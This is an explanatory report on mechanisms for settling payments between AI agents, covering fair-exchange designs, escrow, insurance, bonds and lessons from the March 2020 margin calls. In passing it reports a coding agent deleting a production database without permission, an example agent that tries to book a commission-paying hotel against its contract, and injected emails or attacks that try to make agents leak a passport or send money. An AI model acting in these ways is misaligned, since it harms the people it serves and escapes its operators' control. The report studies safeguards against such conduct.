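Better software can fix most of these faults. By early February 2026, three vendors had confirmed six of the vulnerabilities and fixed some. A seller can protect itself by waiting for settlement before it delivers and by keeping a record of the payments it has accepted. These measures don't protect the buyer if the seller takes the money and stops after step 5.

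### How A402 ties payment to the result

A402, the design by Li and colleagues, aims to make payment final only if the seller has done the work and the buyer's side can read the result. The buyer first funds a payment channel with one seller, which a program called a vault manages for the buyer. The vault and the seller's service both run in trusted execution environments, so each can check which program the other is running.

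A 10-cent request then takes four steps.

1. The vault sets aside 10 cents of the buyer's balance and sends the request to the seller.
2. The seller's protected program does the work, generates a secret number t and encrypts the result with it. It sends the vault the encrypted result and an unfinished signature.
3. The vault checks the unfinished signature and signs a conditional payment.
4. The seller reveals t. The vault decrypts the result, passes it to the buyer and credits the seller with 10 cents.

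The unfinished signature, known as an adaptor signature, matters if the seller tries to collect without completing step 4. In the type that A402 uses, its key part is a number ŝ, and the finished signature contains

s = ŝ + t

To collect on the blockchain, the seller must publish s. The vault already has ŝ, so it can calculate t = s − ŝ and decrypt the result. If ŝ were 40 and t were 7, the seller could collect only by publishing 47, and the vault would subtract 40 to get 7. Real values have up to about 77 digits.

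The seller also sends T = t·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. It is easy to calculate T from t but infeasible to calculate t from T. Before it signs anything, the vault can use T to check that t is the value missing from the signature.

The trusted execution environment prevents a seller from encrypting gibberish, which the signature cannot do, because the agreed program inside it both produces the result and encrypts it. The processor and the company that vouches for it therefore act as a third party in A402. Li and colleagues assume that the hardware keeps data secret, and they exclude attacks that recover the data from side effects such as timing. Their definition of a fair exchange also covers only the seller and the vault, so the buyer still needs the vault to pass on the result.

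The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second on one large server. Each request took 0.34 to 0.37 seconds on average, including a 0.2-second delay that simulated the work. Li and colleagues compare this with about 13 minutes for a payment to become final on Ethereum. But most x402 payments run on faster blockchains, and Li, Wang and Wang describe a typical purchase as taking seconds.

The cost comparison needs a similar adjustment, because its prices are for Ethereum's main network. There, opening and closing an A402 channel cost $3.35 in fees, however many requests came in between, while 100 separate payments modelled on x402 cost $95.02. At those prices, a channel is cheaper from the fourth purchase onward. On Base, the fees that Ling and colleagues report work out at about a quarter of a cent per payment, or 26 cents for 100. A402 would presumably be cheaper on Base too, and might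 still cost a small fraction of what x402 does, but an agent making 100 purchases could save at most 26 cents.

### Escrow, evaluators and proofs

Escrow can make an exchange fair without special hardware. C could put the $90 for A's code in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. When A delivers, an evaluator accepted by both sides examines the code and tells the contract to pay A or refund C. The evaluator can judge the code's quality, but it then faces the same difficulties as the verifiers in RAILS.

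Independent evaluators may also be hard to find. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for publishing agents' identities, their ratings and independent checks of their work. By mid-May 2026, it had more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains, but the researchers had found no live deployment of the registry for independent checks.

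In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) make payment depend on a mathematical proof that the contract's goal has been met. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows the family's passport to be sent only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. The agency's €300 fee is held in escrow. The parties write these terms in a formal language, and the agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its tools. Before using a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract. The agent has to find this proof, which can be hard, while the Airlock only has to check it.

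The agent first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, but no valid proof exists, so the booking doesn't go through. It asks for a rating, gets a 5, and gets the same 5 when it asks again. Later, it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unfamiliar address, and the Airlock blocks that too. B's promise about the customer records needs this kind of prevention. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves that the goal is met and the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

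The proof is about the Airlock's records, which can be wrong. If a booking service mistakenly confirms a room, the proof still succeeds and the agency still gets its fee. The exchange also still relies on an evaluator, an AI model that rates the hotels using a prompt both sides chose in advance. Both sides agree to treat its verdict as the truth. Fixing the model and prompt beforehand prevents either side from trying others to get a better verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. The agency also takes a risk, since it could do everything correctly and earn nothing if the consulate says no.

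### Delivered, run as agreed, and good

A buyer may want three guarantees: that it will receive something if it pays, that the seller ran the agreed program, and that the work is good. The designs differ in which of these they offer.

| | Something arrives | The agreed program ran | The work is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | No | No | No |
| A402 | Yes, at the vault | Yes, if the hardware is sound | No |
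| Escrow with an evaluator | Yes, if the evaluator checks correctly | Only with evidence from elsewhere | In the evaluator's opinion |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | If the goal requires it and the records are right | If the goal requires it and the records are right | As far as the contract defines it |

Atomic settlement can secure at most the first two guarantees. Even if A402 shows that A gave C's exact instructions to the AI model C chose, the model may still have written code that crashes. The second guarantee is enough for some purchases, such as the output of a particular simulation, where running the simulation correctly is the whole job. C could also include its own tests in the agreed program, so that A gets paid only if the code passes them, but the tests might miss a fault that C cares about.

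Even when the right program runs, the two sides may not be able to set a fair price. Many AI models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, which costs the seller money but which the buyer never sees. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* includes a proof that a price based only on the visible answer cannot suit both sides. Suppose the same answer can cost the seller anything from C_min to C_max, depending on the hidden reasoning, and the price is P. A buyer whose answer was cheap to produce pays P/C_min times its cost. If the answer was expensive, the seller spends C_max/P times what it receives. Multiplying the two gives

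(P / C_min) × (C_max / P) = C_max / C_min

Changing the price reduces one side's disadvantage only by increasing the other's. If an answer costs between 1 and 9 cents to produce, the best compromise is a price of 3 cents. The buyer then pays three times the cost of a cheap answer, and the seller recovers a third of the cost of an expensive one. A trusted execution environment could help by measuring the hidden reasoning and including it in a signed price.

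### Selling data

Data is a hard case because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962, buyers don't know what information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have got it for nothing. If B offers refunds, a dishonest buyer can keep a copy and get the data free, but without refunds a dishonest seller can get away with selling junk. Atomic settlement makes the money and the file change hands together, but A still can't see the contents until the payment is final.

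A sample helps, provided B does not choose it. B could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each of its 10,000 records, which commits B to their contents without revealing them. A could then pick 100 records at random to inspect, so B would reveal only 1% of the data. If 5% of the records are bad, the chance that all 100 are good is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But A can catch only faults it recognizes, and an invented phone number looks much like a real one. A protected program could instead run A's test on the whole dataset and reveal only whether it passed, but this would also miss any faults the test can't detect.

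A continuing supply of data is easier. An agent buying share price data can pay for each price separately and stop when one is missing or wrong, so it risks only one small payment.

The seller also has to worry about copies after the sale. When Li, Wang and Wang set up a common type of web server to store responses for reuse, it gave one paid response to all 1,000 later visitors, none of whom had paid. Instructing the server not to store the response fixed this completely, but it would not stop a buyer from reselling the data.

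### Paying in full every time

Exchanging work and payment at the same moment leaves nothing to net, so A, B and C would have to lock up the full $270 in A402 channels, as they would in a single Bajillion epoch. In another version of A402, the vault holds a buyer's whole deposit and divides it among channels as needed, but a dollar committed to one channel still cannot back a purchase in another. Locking up money hardly matters for a query that takes half a second, but if A needs a month to write the code, C's $90 is idle for a month.

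Currency traders avoid much of this cost. CLS settles both payments of each trade in full, but a bank pays in only its net amount in each currency. This works because CLS lets a bank's account go negative in one currency during the day, within limits, as long as its overall balance is positive. Agents could do something similar only through a hub willing to extend this short-term credit.

Full funding also leaves part of the loss uncovered. If A never finishes the code, C gets its $90 back but may have to pay another agent $150 and wait several more weeks. Herstatt's trading partners would have had a smaller version of this problem even with CLS. They would have kept their marks but still needed to buy dollars from someone else at the market price by then.

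## The Agentic Risk Standard: escrow, collateral and insurance for agents' work

If A abandons the code, a refund leaves C $60 short of the price of a replacement. A derivatives clearinghouse covers this kind of loss with initial margin. To do the same, a hub would have to know how likely A is to fail and how much that failure could cost.

### How a clearinghouse sizes margin

A clearinghouse estimates how far prices could move against it between a member's last payment and the day it finishes replacing that member's contracts. International standards require initial margin to cover at least 99% of the possible outcomes over that period. EU rules raise this to 99.5% for derivatives traded outside exchanges, and assume that replacing them takes at least five business days.

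In the wheat trade, suppose the clearinghouse expects to need two days to replace the dealer. It looks at 500 past two-day periods and finds that wheat rose by more than $15 a tonne in only five of them. On 100 tonnes, margin of $1,500 would have covered the other 99%. If daily price changes are independent and follow a bell curve, a formula gives a similar answer:

initial margin = size of position × z × σ × √h

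Here σ is the standard deviation of the daily price change, h is the number of days it takes to replace the position, and z is 2.33 for 99% coverage. With σ at $4.50 and h at two days, the margin is about $1,480. If replacing the dealer took eight days, the margin would double. Real prices jump more often than a bell curve implies, so clearinghouses also use actual price histories and scenarios from past crises.

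An agent's task has no price history. The nearest substitute is a record of how often similar jobs failed and what the failures cost, but the 99% rule works badly with such a record. Suppose A fails at 5% of jobs like C's, and each failure costs the client $60. The loss is either zero or $60, so covering 99% of cases means collecting the full $60. If A fails at 0.5% of jobs, the same rule requires nothing.

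A hub that guaranteed many jobs could plan around the average failure rate. If it guaranteed 1,000 jobs, each with an independent 5% chance of failure, it would expect 50 failures, with only a 1% chance of more than about 67. It could cover 67 failures with about $4 per job. But agents built on the same model may fail together, and the failure rate is hard to establish. An agent that has completed 100 jobs without a failure could still plausibly have a failure rate of 3%. If its deployer then switches it to a new model, much of that record is no longer relevant.

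### Fees and principal

The Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), published in April 2026, leaves this estimate to an underwriter, a firm that agrees to pay for specified losses in return for a premium. ARS sets the procedure the underwriter works within. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides jobs by what the user puts at risk before anyone can check the result.

In a fee-only job, such as preparing a slide deck, the user risks only the fee, and escrow is enough to protect it. In a fund-involving job, such as trading, the user also hands over money for the agent to use, called the principal. Escrow cannot protect the principal, because the agent needs that money to do the job. ARS therefore handles the two sums separately, with the fee always in escrow and the principal optionally insured.

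Their main example is a user called Andy who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

1. Andy's assistant agent offers a fee of $0.50. The exchange agent asks for $2, and both sides sign an agreement at that price.
2. The assistant puts the $2 in escrow.
3. The exchange agent requests the $10. The underwriter offers to insure it for a $0.20 premium, provided the exchange agent posts $1 as collateral.
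4. Andy pays the premium and the exchange agent posts the collateral. The assistant must then approve the release of the $10, together with either Andy or the underwriter.
5. The exchange agent changes the money through a bank and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator checks the receipt against the agreement.

If the exchange went as agreed, the agent receives its $2 fee and gets its $1 collateral back, and the underwriter keeps the $0.20 premium. If the agent lost the whole $10 in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and claims the $10. The agent forfeits its $1, which is called **slashing**, and the underwriter pays the other $9. At a $0.20 premium, the underwriter breaks even if about 2.2% of such jobs end in a total loss. If the agent had refused to post collateral, Andy could have cancelled or gone ahead uninsured.

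The two kinds of job overlap, because a fee-only job can still cause losses beyond the fee. Hua, Peng and colleagues treat filing a tax return as a fee-only job, yet they point out that a mistake can lead to penalties and audits. Similarly, the fee-only track would not pay for a replacement for C's code or for an outage that the code caused. Hua, Peng and colleagues restrict their model to monetary assets and note that many other harms have no agreed price.

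ARS also needs someone to decide whether the job succeeded, as RAILS does. A bank receipt makes that easy for a currency exchange.

Two of the seven researchers work for t54.ai, the company that publishes the ARS code, and a third works for Virtuals ACP, whose escrow procedure for agents resembles the fee track. Both companies could benefit if the standard were widely adopted.

### A simulated underwriter

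To test the insurance track, Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 fund-involving jobs. The typical job put about $55 at risk, though a few were much larger, and 15% of jobs failed on average. The underwriter estimated each job's failure rate and set the collateral on an S-shaped curve, from a small share of the principal for safe jobs to nearly all of it for risky ones. It charged

premium = estimated failure rate × (principal − collateral) × (1 + λ)

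where λ is a markup for costs, capital and profit. Users bought the insurance if it looked cheaper than the loss they expected, judging from about 100 of the provider's past jobs. Providers accepted 90% of requests for negligible collateral but only 10% of requests for full collateral. When a provider refused, the user went ahead uninsured half the time and otherwise cancelled. Hua, Peng and colleagues chose these rates for illustration and did not fit them to a real market.

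With perfect estimates and no markup, users insured 44.6% of jobs and their total losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. A 10% markup left it with $3,419. Its balance peaked at $9,431 with a 60% markup. At a 100% markup, users insured only 12.6% of jobs and their total losses fell by 24%.

Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude that a premium equal to the expected loss is too low. They are probably right, but the $1,412 is weak evidence. Without a markup, the underwriter's expected profit is exactly zero, so it could finish ahead or behind by luck, and the simulation used only one fixed sequence of random numbers. The underwriter also needs capital to survive a bad run, and has no expected profit from which to build it.

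Errors in the estimates did more damage. If the underwriter misses a fraction fn of the true risk and sees a fraction fp of risk where there is none, its estimate of a failure rate p becomes

p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp

If an underwriter misses half the risk on a job with a 15% failure rate, it estimates the rate at 7.5% and sets both the premium and the collateral too low. When the underwriter missed all the risk, it ended $67,483 in debt, and users insured 82% of jobs because the insurance was so cheap.

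Low estimates also produced the largest reduction in users' losses, up to 91%. This figure is misleading because the simulation counts every insured user as fully paid even after the underwriter has run out of money. Overestimating risk was safer for the underwriter but more expensive for everyone else, including reliable providers, who had to post too much collateral.

Collateral also prevented some failures. In the tests that varied the markup, 12 to 23% fewer jobs failed, largely because providers refused to post collateral and users then cancelled. Some of the cancelled jobs would have succeeded.

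### Paying for a broken rule

An underwriter has less to estimate if it covers only events that a program can recognize. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, October 2026) describes Verifiable Agent Insurance (VAI), which pays a fixed sum when an agent breaks a stated rule. In one example, an email assistant may write only to people on a list. Its deployer locks 1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in a smart contract, which pays the affected user 0.1 ETH for each proven violation. Other rules can require permission before a deletion, limit payments to approved merchants, or cap how often an agent does something.

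VAI records each use of a tool, such as sending an email or changing a file, and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and puts up a small bond, which goes to the deployer if the claim fails. The deployer has three days to give the full record to an independent verifier. If the deployer doesn't, or if the record doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins the claim.

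The researchers tested VAI on recorded runs from three collections of test tasks, in which 709 runs contained violations. VAI caught 63.6% of them. It caught more than 90% on AgentDojo, where outsiders try to trick agents into actions such as sending the attackers money, but only 16 to 19% on τ³-bench, where customer-service agents must follow an airline's or a shop's policies. Much of the evidence it needed on τ³-bench, such as whether a customer had agreed to a change, was in ordinary conversation that its programs could not check. When the researchers had the agents record consent in a fixed format, detection on τ³-bench rose to around 60%, and the overall rate rose to 79.8%.

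VAI also flagged 6.7% of the runs that contained no violation. In one, a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and supplied her address, but the address was not on the approved list. If violations were rare, most flags would be false. For example, if 1% of 10,000 runs broke a rule, VAI would catch about 64 of the 100 violations and flag about 660 runs that broke no rule. Users whose runs were flagged would have reason to file a claim even if they had not been harmed.

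The fixed payout also doesn't vary with the user's loss. If the same rule covers both cases, a company whose agent deletes its main database without permission gets the same sum as one whose agent deletes a test file. The money may also be gone by the time a user claims it, because one deposit backs a given promise to all of a deployer's users. A deployer that knows how to trigger a violation could do so in its own sessions and claim the deposit back before anyone else does.

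### Paying for what repairs leave behind

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes Recourse, a design that ties payment to the actual damage. Recourse covers only damage that someone can limit, measure and at least try to repair. If an agent deletes too many rows from a database, Recourse first restores a backup. It then pays for the rows still missing and the database's downtime, using a formula that both sides accepted beforehand, up to $1,000 in the main example.

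This excludes stolen data, public leaks and irreversible payments, so Recourse would not have covered the Drift theft. It also would not cover Andy if the exchange agent sent the $10 to a thief. Automatic payment also requires evidence that the database provider has signed or that anyone can check. Weaker evidence goes to arbitrators. In the researchers' trials with real software, the receipts came from programs that the agent's operator controlled, so those claims would have needed arbitration.

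In simulated database accidents, Recourse left 49.8% less harm uncompensated than a system that only checked permissions and attempted repairs. Ordinary escrow run by one company achieved the same reduction with the same payout rule. The argument for putting the bond on a blockchain is therefore that no company can refuse to release it.

Payouts explain only part of the improvement. In one set of simulations, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of the reduction, and Recourse avoided the other 1,332 by not running harmful actions that the comparison system ran.

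The simulations are more informative about the size of the bond. Bindschaedler and colleagues set it at ten times the maximum payout because several claims can arrive at once. That bond covered eight simultaneous failures in full but not sixteen. Losses rose about fivefold when claimants exaggerated and nobody was there to challenge them.

### When a bond deters cheating

So far, collateral has been a source of compensation. It can also make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a deployer could gain g by cheating, would lose a bond of B if caught, and faces a chance q of being caught. Its expected profit from cheating is g − qB. Cheating does not pay if

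**q × B > g**

Suppose A could save $40 by running a cheaper model than the one C paid for. If C has an even chance of noticing, the bond must exceed $80. If C notices only 16% of the time, the bond must exceed $250. The 16% figure is roughly VAI's detection rate for one model on τ³-bench before the researchers improved its records.

False accusations weaken the bond's effect, because an honest deployer can lose its bond too. If this happens with probability a, an honest deployer loses aB on average, and the condition becomes (q − a) × B > g. With VAI's overall rates of 63.6% for q and 6.7% for a, the bond needed to deter a $40 gain rises from $63 to about $70. An honest deployer would then lose nearly $5 per job on average, if every false alarm led to a claim.

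The $1 of collateral in the currency exchange fails this test. An agent that kept Andy's $10 would almost certainly be caught, but it would lose only the $1 and its $2 fee. The collateral would have to exceed $8 to make honesty more profitable than theft. With only $1 of collateral, something else has to keep the agent honest, such as the threat of a lawsuit or the prospect of future business.

### Reputation and new identities

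If getting caught also costs the deployer future business worth L, the condition becomes

q × (B + L) > g

L may be small for agents, because a deployer can often abandon a disgraced agent and register another. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice and finds that a good reputation can make cheating more tempting, because clients trust a reputable agent with more money.

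At the baseline values in their model, an agent that handles $100 of business per period can earn $6 in fees each period or steal $70 once. If it discounts the future at 10% a period, the endless stream of fees is worth $60, so each additional $100 of business adds more to the gain from theft than to the value of staying honest. At 5%, the fees are worth $120, and keeping a good reputation is worth more than stealing. These figures leave out what the agent could earn under a new identity after the theft, which would make cheating slightly more attractive.

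A stake can make theft unprofitable. Suppose the first agent must lock up $30 for every $100 it handles, at a cost of 3% a period. Its net income falls to $5.10 a period, which makes its future income worth $51. A theft would now cost it the $30 stake and the $51 of future income, a total of $81, which is more than the $70 it would gain. But Gatta and colleagues assume that a thief always loses its stake. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the expected cost falls to $40.50 and theft is profitable again.

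They also find that stakes weaken the incentive to invest in quality, even when everyone is honest. Locked-up money makes each unit of business less profitable, so an honest agent gains less from the extra business that better quality would attract. A hub should therefore set the stake no higher than is needed to deter cheating.

Chen and Golab (2026), in *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments*, use future business to reduce the collateral that a buyer needs. Their model covers small payments in general, not only those between agents. A buyer with collateral S can run up a debt of v. If access to credit is worth u to it each period and δ is the value today of a dollar next period, it will repay when

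δu / (1 − δ) ≥ v − S

The left side is the value of future access, and the right side is what the buyer would gain by defaulting. If the buyer can owe $100, values access at $2 a period and has a discount factor δ of 0.95, future access is worth $38, so $62 of collateral is enough to deter default.

If a defaulter could open a new account with the same credit limit, it would lose nothing by defaulting, so it would have to post the full $100 of collateral. Chen and Golab suggest low starting limits, identity credentials, or requiring defaulters to repay before they return. They also assume that everyone learns of every default, which is reasonable for an unpaid debt on a blockchain but much less so for faulty code. They used their prototype to measure transaction fees, so how real buyers would respond remains untested.

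This kind of credit would make netting useful again for A, B and C. A hub could let them deposit less than the full $270 if their deployers valued continued access and could not easily replace their identities.

### Why honest errors remain

The deterrence condition depends on what a deployer gains by cheating, while compensation depends on what the victim loses. These amounts are the same in a theft but can be very different in an accident. When a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database in 2025, Replit gained nothing. A bond of any size would therefore have satisfied the deterrence condition without preventing the deletion.

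A bond can make a deployer more careful. If a $1,000 bond is at stake and more testing would cut the error rate from 5% to 2%, the testing is worth up to $30 per job to the deployer, who will not pay for it if it costs $50 per job. No affordable test catches every error, and the agent may not detect its own mistake, in which case the prospect of losing the bond cannot change what it does.

Preventing these errors requires direct controls on the agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat incentives as part of one of four layers of defence, because they expect no single measure to be enough. They propose that people check agents' code, payments and messages before these affect outside systems. Requiring approval before the deletion would have helped Replit's customer more than a bond, provided someone read the request.

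A hub must also decide who receives a forfeited bond. VAI pays the user who files the claim, which gives users a reason to look for violations but gives outsiders nothing. Forfeited bonds could instead go into an insurance pool for people no contract protects, such as the customers in a leaked database. The pool would start empty and grow only when someone caught a failure by an agent that had posted collateral.

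### Who can afford a bond

Large bonds exclude deployers without spare money, however good their agents are. If A's deployer must post $60 for each $90 job and A works on 20 jobs at a time, the deployer has $1,200 locked up. A large software company would hardly notice, but a student with an excellent coding agent might have to turn work away. The burden is heaviest when jobs take a long time to finish and check.

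New deployers are at a further disadvantage because they have no record to justify a smaller bond. They could start with small jobs, as Chen and Golab's low starting limits imply, but their record on those may be a poor guide to how they would perform on larger ones. An agent that has never failed at a $5 job may be waiting to cheat on a $5,000 one, or may be unable to do it.

Another firm could post the bond for a fee, as sureties do for building contractors, and Bindschaedler and colleagues allow for this in Recourse. If the $60 bond has a 5% chance of being lost, the surety might charge $4 per job, and A's deployer would need $80 for its 20 jobs instead of $1,200. The surety has to estimate how often A fails from the same thin record that the hub had. The arrangement also removes much of A's reason to be careful, unless the surety raises the fee after a failure or can recover the money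 from A's deployer.

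## The margin calls of March 2020: how collateral demands spread stress

A surety that raises its fee after A fails is reacting to one agent's record, but a hub would have reason to raise many agents' bonds at once if someone found a fault in an AI model they all use. Derivatives clearinghouses demanded more collateral from many firms at once in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic caused violent price swings. The extra collateral protected the clearinghouses, but some firms had to sell assets or borrow to provide it when cash was already scarce.

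### What clearinghouses demanded

The most detailed account is *Review of margining practices* (2022) by BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO, three international bodies of bank supervisors, central banks and securities regulators. They surveyed about 50 clearinghouses. Daily calls for variation margin rose from around $25 billion in February to $140 billion on March 9, and exceeded $100 billion on five more days that month.

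Required initial margin rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and mid-March. Firms also left an extra $115 billion with clearinghouses beyond what the rules required. About two thirds of the increase in required margin was for exchange-traded futures and options, where requirements rose by 62%. Requirements more than quadrupled for shares, from a much smaller base, and rose by about 20% for interest-rate swaps and currency contracts.

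The two kinds of margin affect the supply of cash differently. Clearinghouses keep initial margin but pass variation margin on to the winning side, although some hold variation margin collected during the day until the evening. During March, clearinghouses' deposits at the US Federal Reserve grew from around $70 billion to more than $270 billion, according to Huang and Takáts (2020), *The CCP-bank nexus in the time of Covid-19*, as quoted by CCP Global, the clearinghouses' trade association.

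To find out why initial margin rose, BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO asked clearinghouses to recalculate it as if nobody had traded since the beginning of March. The recalculated totals rose about as much as the real ones. Most of the increase therefore came from volatile prices and the models' response to them, not from larger positions.

### Who had to pay

Banks and brokers that were members of clearinghouses mostly coped with the margin calls. Even among the one-third of members whose margin payments were largest relative to their cash and easily sold assets, daily payments stayed below 2.5% of those resources. Only 5% of the members surveyed reported delays in margin payments.

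Their clients, such as investment funds and insurers, had more varied experiences. Hedge funds' daily variation margin payments and receipts grew more than tenfold. Insurers and pension funds received variation margin until about mid-March, then had to pay most of it back when interest rates reversed. More than half of the clients surveyed said cleared derivatives had not increased their need for cash, but some needed much more than they had expected. Of the small and medium-sized clients, 31% called their largest margin calls unpredictable, compared with 16% of large clients.

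Clients met at least 93% of calls on the day they were due, usually from cash they already had. Some of the rest came from borrowing and selling assets. The ECB's *Lessons learned from initial margin calls during the March 2020 market turmoil* (2021) describes non-bank firms that sold bonds, borrowed against securities, or withdrew cash from money market funds, which investors use much like bank accounts.

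### How one margin call leads to another

These responses can lead to further calls:

1. Prices start to move more than usual.
2. The clearinghouse's margin model, which relies on past price changes, produces a higher figure. Under the formula used for the wheat trade, margin doubles when the typical daily price change doubles.
3. Firms without enough cash sell assets or borrow.
4. If few buyers are willing to trade, the sales push prices down. Firms that borrow compete with others for the same scarce cash.
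5. The new price falls cause more variation margin calls and also enter the margin model, which raises initial margin again.

Regulators call margin that behaves this way **procyclical**, meaning that it rises with stress and so adds to it.

The size of the effect depends on how much extra margin each call produces. Suppose every dollar of calls leads to sales that cause another k dollars of calls. A first call of F then grows to

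F + kF + k²F + … = F / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. If k is 0.2, a first call of $100 million grows to $125 million. If k is 0.5, it grows to $200 million. At 1 or above, the calls would keep growing until something else stopped them, such as new buyers or firms running out of assets to sell. The value of k is likely to rise during a crisis, because the same sale moves prices further when buyers are scarce.

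The evidence from March 2020 shows the direction of this effect more clearly than its size. BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO found that firms trying to raise cash at the same time appeared to spread the stress further, and that some sales to meet margin calls may have contributed. But firms also needed cash for other reasons, including investor withdrawals, and the three bodies state that margin calls were not the sole or main cause of the rush for cash.

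Central banks interrupted the process by cutting interest rates, buying government bonds and setting up lending programmes, while regulators relaxed some rules so that banks could lend more. The bond purchases supported prices (step 4), and the lending gave firms an alternative to selling (step 3). According to the review, these measures helped clients avoid fire sales, so the mild outcome doesn't show that the clearing system could have coped without help.

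### The case for large margin calls

If clearinghouses had left initial margin unchanged, a member's failure could have caused much larger losses for everyone else. Derivatives traded without a clearinghouse give some idea of the risk, because most large banks calculate initial margin on them with a shared model whose requirements stayed roughly flat in March. The model is designed to respond slowly to volatility.

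Banks and brokers reported a one-day gain larger than the collateral held against it in fewer than 1% of their results in February and more than 5% in March. The average excess rose from under $5 million to over $100 million. A bank would have lost that excess if the other side had failed that day.

Clearinghouses had shortfalls too, but these were generally less than 15% of their default funds, with a peak of 30% among those clearing bonds. Before the final review appeared, the clearinghouses' association, then called CCP12, argued that clearinghouses' models had worked as they should, since they had met the required levels of coverage and margin had risen by less than volatility (CCP12, 2022). The Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) found that clearinghouses had remained resilient but that some calls might have been larger than expected.

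This is a good defence of high margin in a crisis, but a weaker one of low margin beforehand. Huang and Takáts attribute the size of the increases to how clearinghouses design their models. *Central banks need to reassess margin increases* (Basar, 2020) reports that Huang and Takáts found some models relied on short periods of calm prices and seem to have underestimated volatility. Clearinghouses using those models then had to raise margin when cash was hardest to find.

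### Steadier margin costs more in calm times

Clearinghouses can reduce the jump by collecting more before a crisis. In the wheat trade, the dealer's initial margin was about $1,480 with a typical daily price change of $4.50. If the typical change triples to $13.50, the dealer needs $4,450. Three remedies would reduce the extra amount it must find:

| Rule | Margin in calm times | Margin in the crisis | Extra to pay |
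|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $1,480 | $4,450 | $2,970 |
| A 25% buffer that counts towards the new requirement | $1,850 | $4,450 | $2,600 |
| A floor of $1,980 | $1,980 | $4,450 | $2,470 |
| A 25% weight on an equally severe past crisis | $2,220 | $4,450 | $2,230 |

Each dollar that the dealer avoids paying in the crisis is a dollar it must keep with the clearinghouse throughout the calm years.

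A longer look-back period, the stretch of past prices from which the model calculates volatility, makes margin steadier. Suppose the crisis has lasted ten days and all the earlier prices were calm. A model that looks back 100 days would set margin at about $1,990, while one that looks back 1,000 days would set it at $1,540, because ten bad days hardly affect the longer average. If prices remain this volatile, both figures are far below the $4,450 needed. Looking back further is safer if it captures an earlier crisis. If the 1,000 days already included 100 equally volatile ones, margin would have been $1,990 before the new crisis began, though this again costs the dealer more in calm times.

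A clearinghouse can also limit how quickly margin rises. About 40% of the clearinghouses surveyed reported a limit or target for increases, ranging from 25% to 80% over five days. A strict limit gives members time to find cash but leaves the clearinghouse short of collateral if one of them fails in the meantime.

BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), a follow-up to the review, therefore proposes that clearinghouses assess coverage, cost and responsiveness together. Most of the 28 clearinghouses surveyed put coverage first, as international standards encourage. Newer models haven't removed the trade-off. They reduce sudden jumps in margin, but clearing banks complain that they are less predictable and tend to set margin too low, according to Clancy's *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models* (2026).

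### Warning firms in advance

Advance disclosure helps a firm keep enough cash ready for a margin call, though it doesn't make the call smaller. In the 2022 review, only 46% of members said they could estimate a clearinghouse's call before it arrived. The follow-up found that 82% of clearinghouses offered a margin simulator, a tool that calculates the margin on a given set of contracts. Of these, only 14% let users see what margin would be under stressed market conditions.

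The follow-up's ten proposals would make such simulations standard and have clearinghouses publish how much margin rose compared with volatility. In May 2026, CPMI-IOSCO (2026) began consulting on how to write the first eight into guidance and disclosure standards for clearinghouses. The other two would require members to explain margin to their clients and tell clearinghouses about their exposures elsewhere.

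Members and clearinghouses disagree about how much to disclose. The futures industry's trade association, FIA (2026), wants simulators to include the extra charges that clearinghouses add for risks such as very large positions. CCP Global (2026) replies that some of these charges are hard or impossible to simulate meaningfully because they depend on the individual member or on the clearinghouse's judgment.

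Some of its members also object to publishing a measure of responsiveness for individual contracts, because clearinghouses set margin on a member's whole portfolio. If a member has bought one oil contract and sold a similar one, margin on each alone could double while margin on the pair barely changed. A figure from a calm period could also lead firms to keep too little cash for a crisis. These are good reasons not to treat the measure as a forecast, but firms still need to know how large a margin call could be. In the second quarter of 2026, the US securities clearinghouse NSCC made a record margin call of $27.6 billion (Walker, 2026, *NSCC issues record $27.6bn margin call in Q2*).

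### An invented cascade among agents

Agents' bonds could create a similar loop if a hub based them on measured failure rates. In this invented example, a hub has 100 deployers, each with agents working on ten jobs. A failed job costs the client $500. The hub requires each deployer to post a bond of $10 per current job for every failure in its last 100 jobs. Each deployer starts with five failures, so it has posted $50 per job, or $500 for its ten jobs.

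Sixty deployers use the same AI model. A researcher discovers that the model misreads dates in some spreadsheets. The same day, the hub raises its estimate of these deployers' failure rate from 5% to 10% and doubles each deployer's bond to $1,000. Together, they must find another $30,000.

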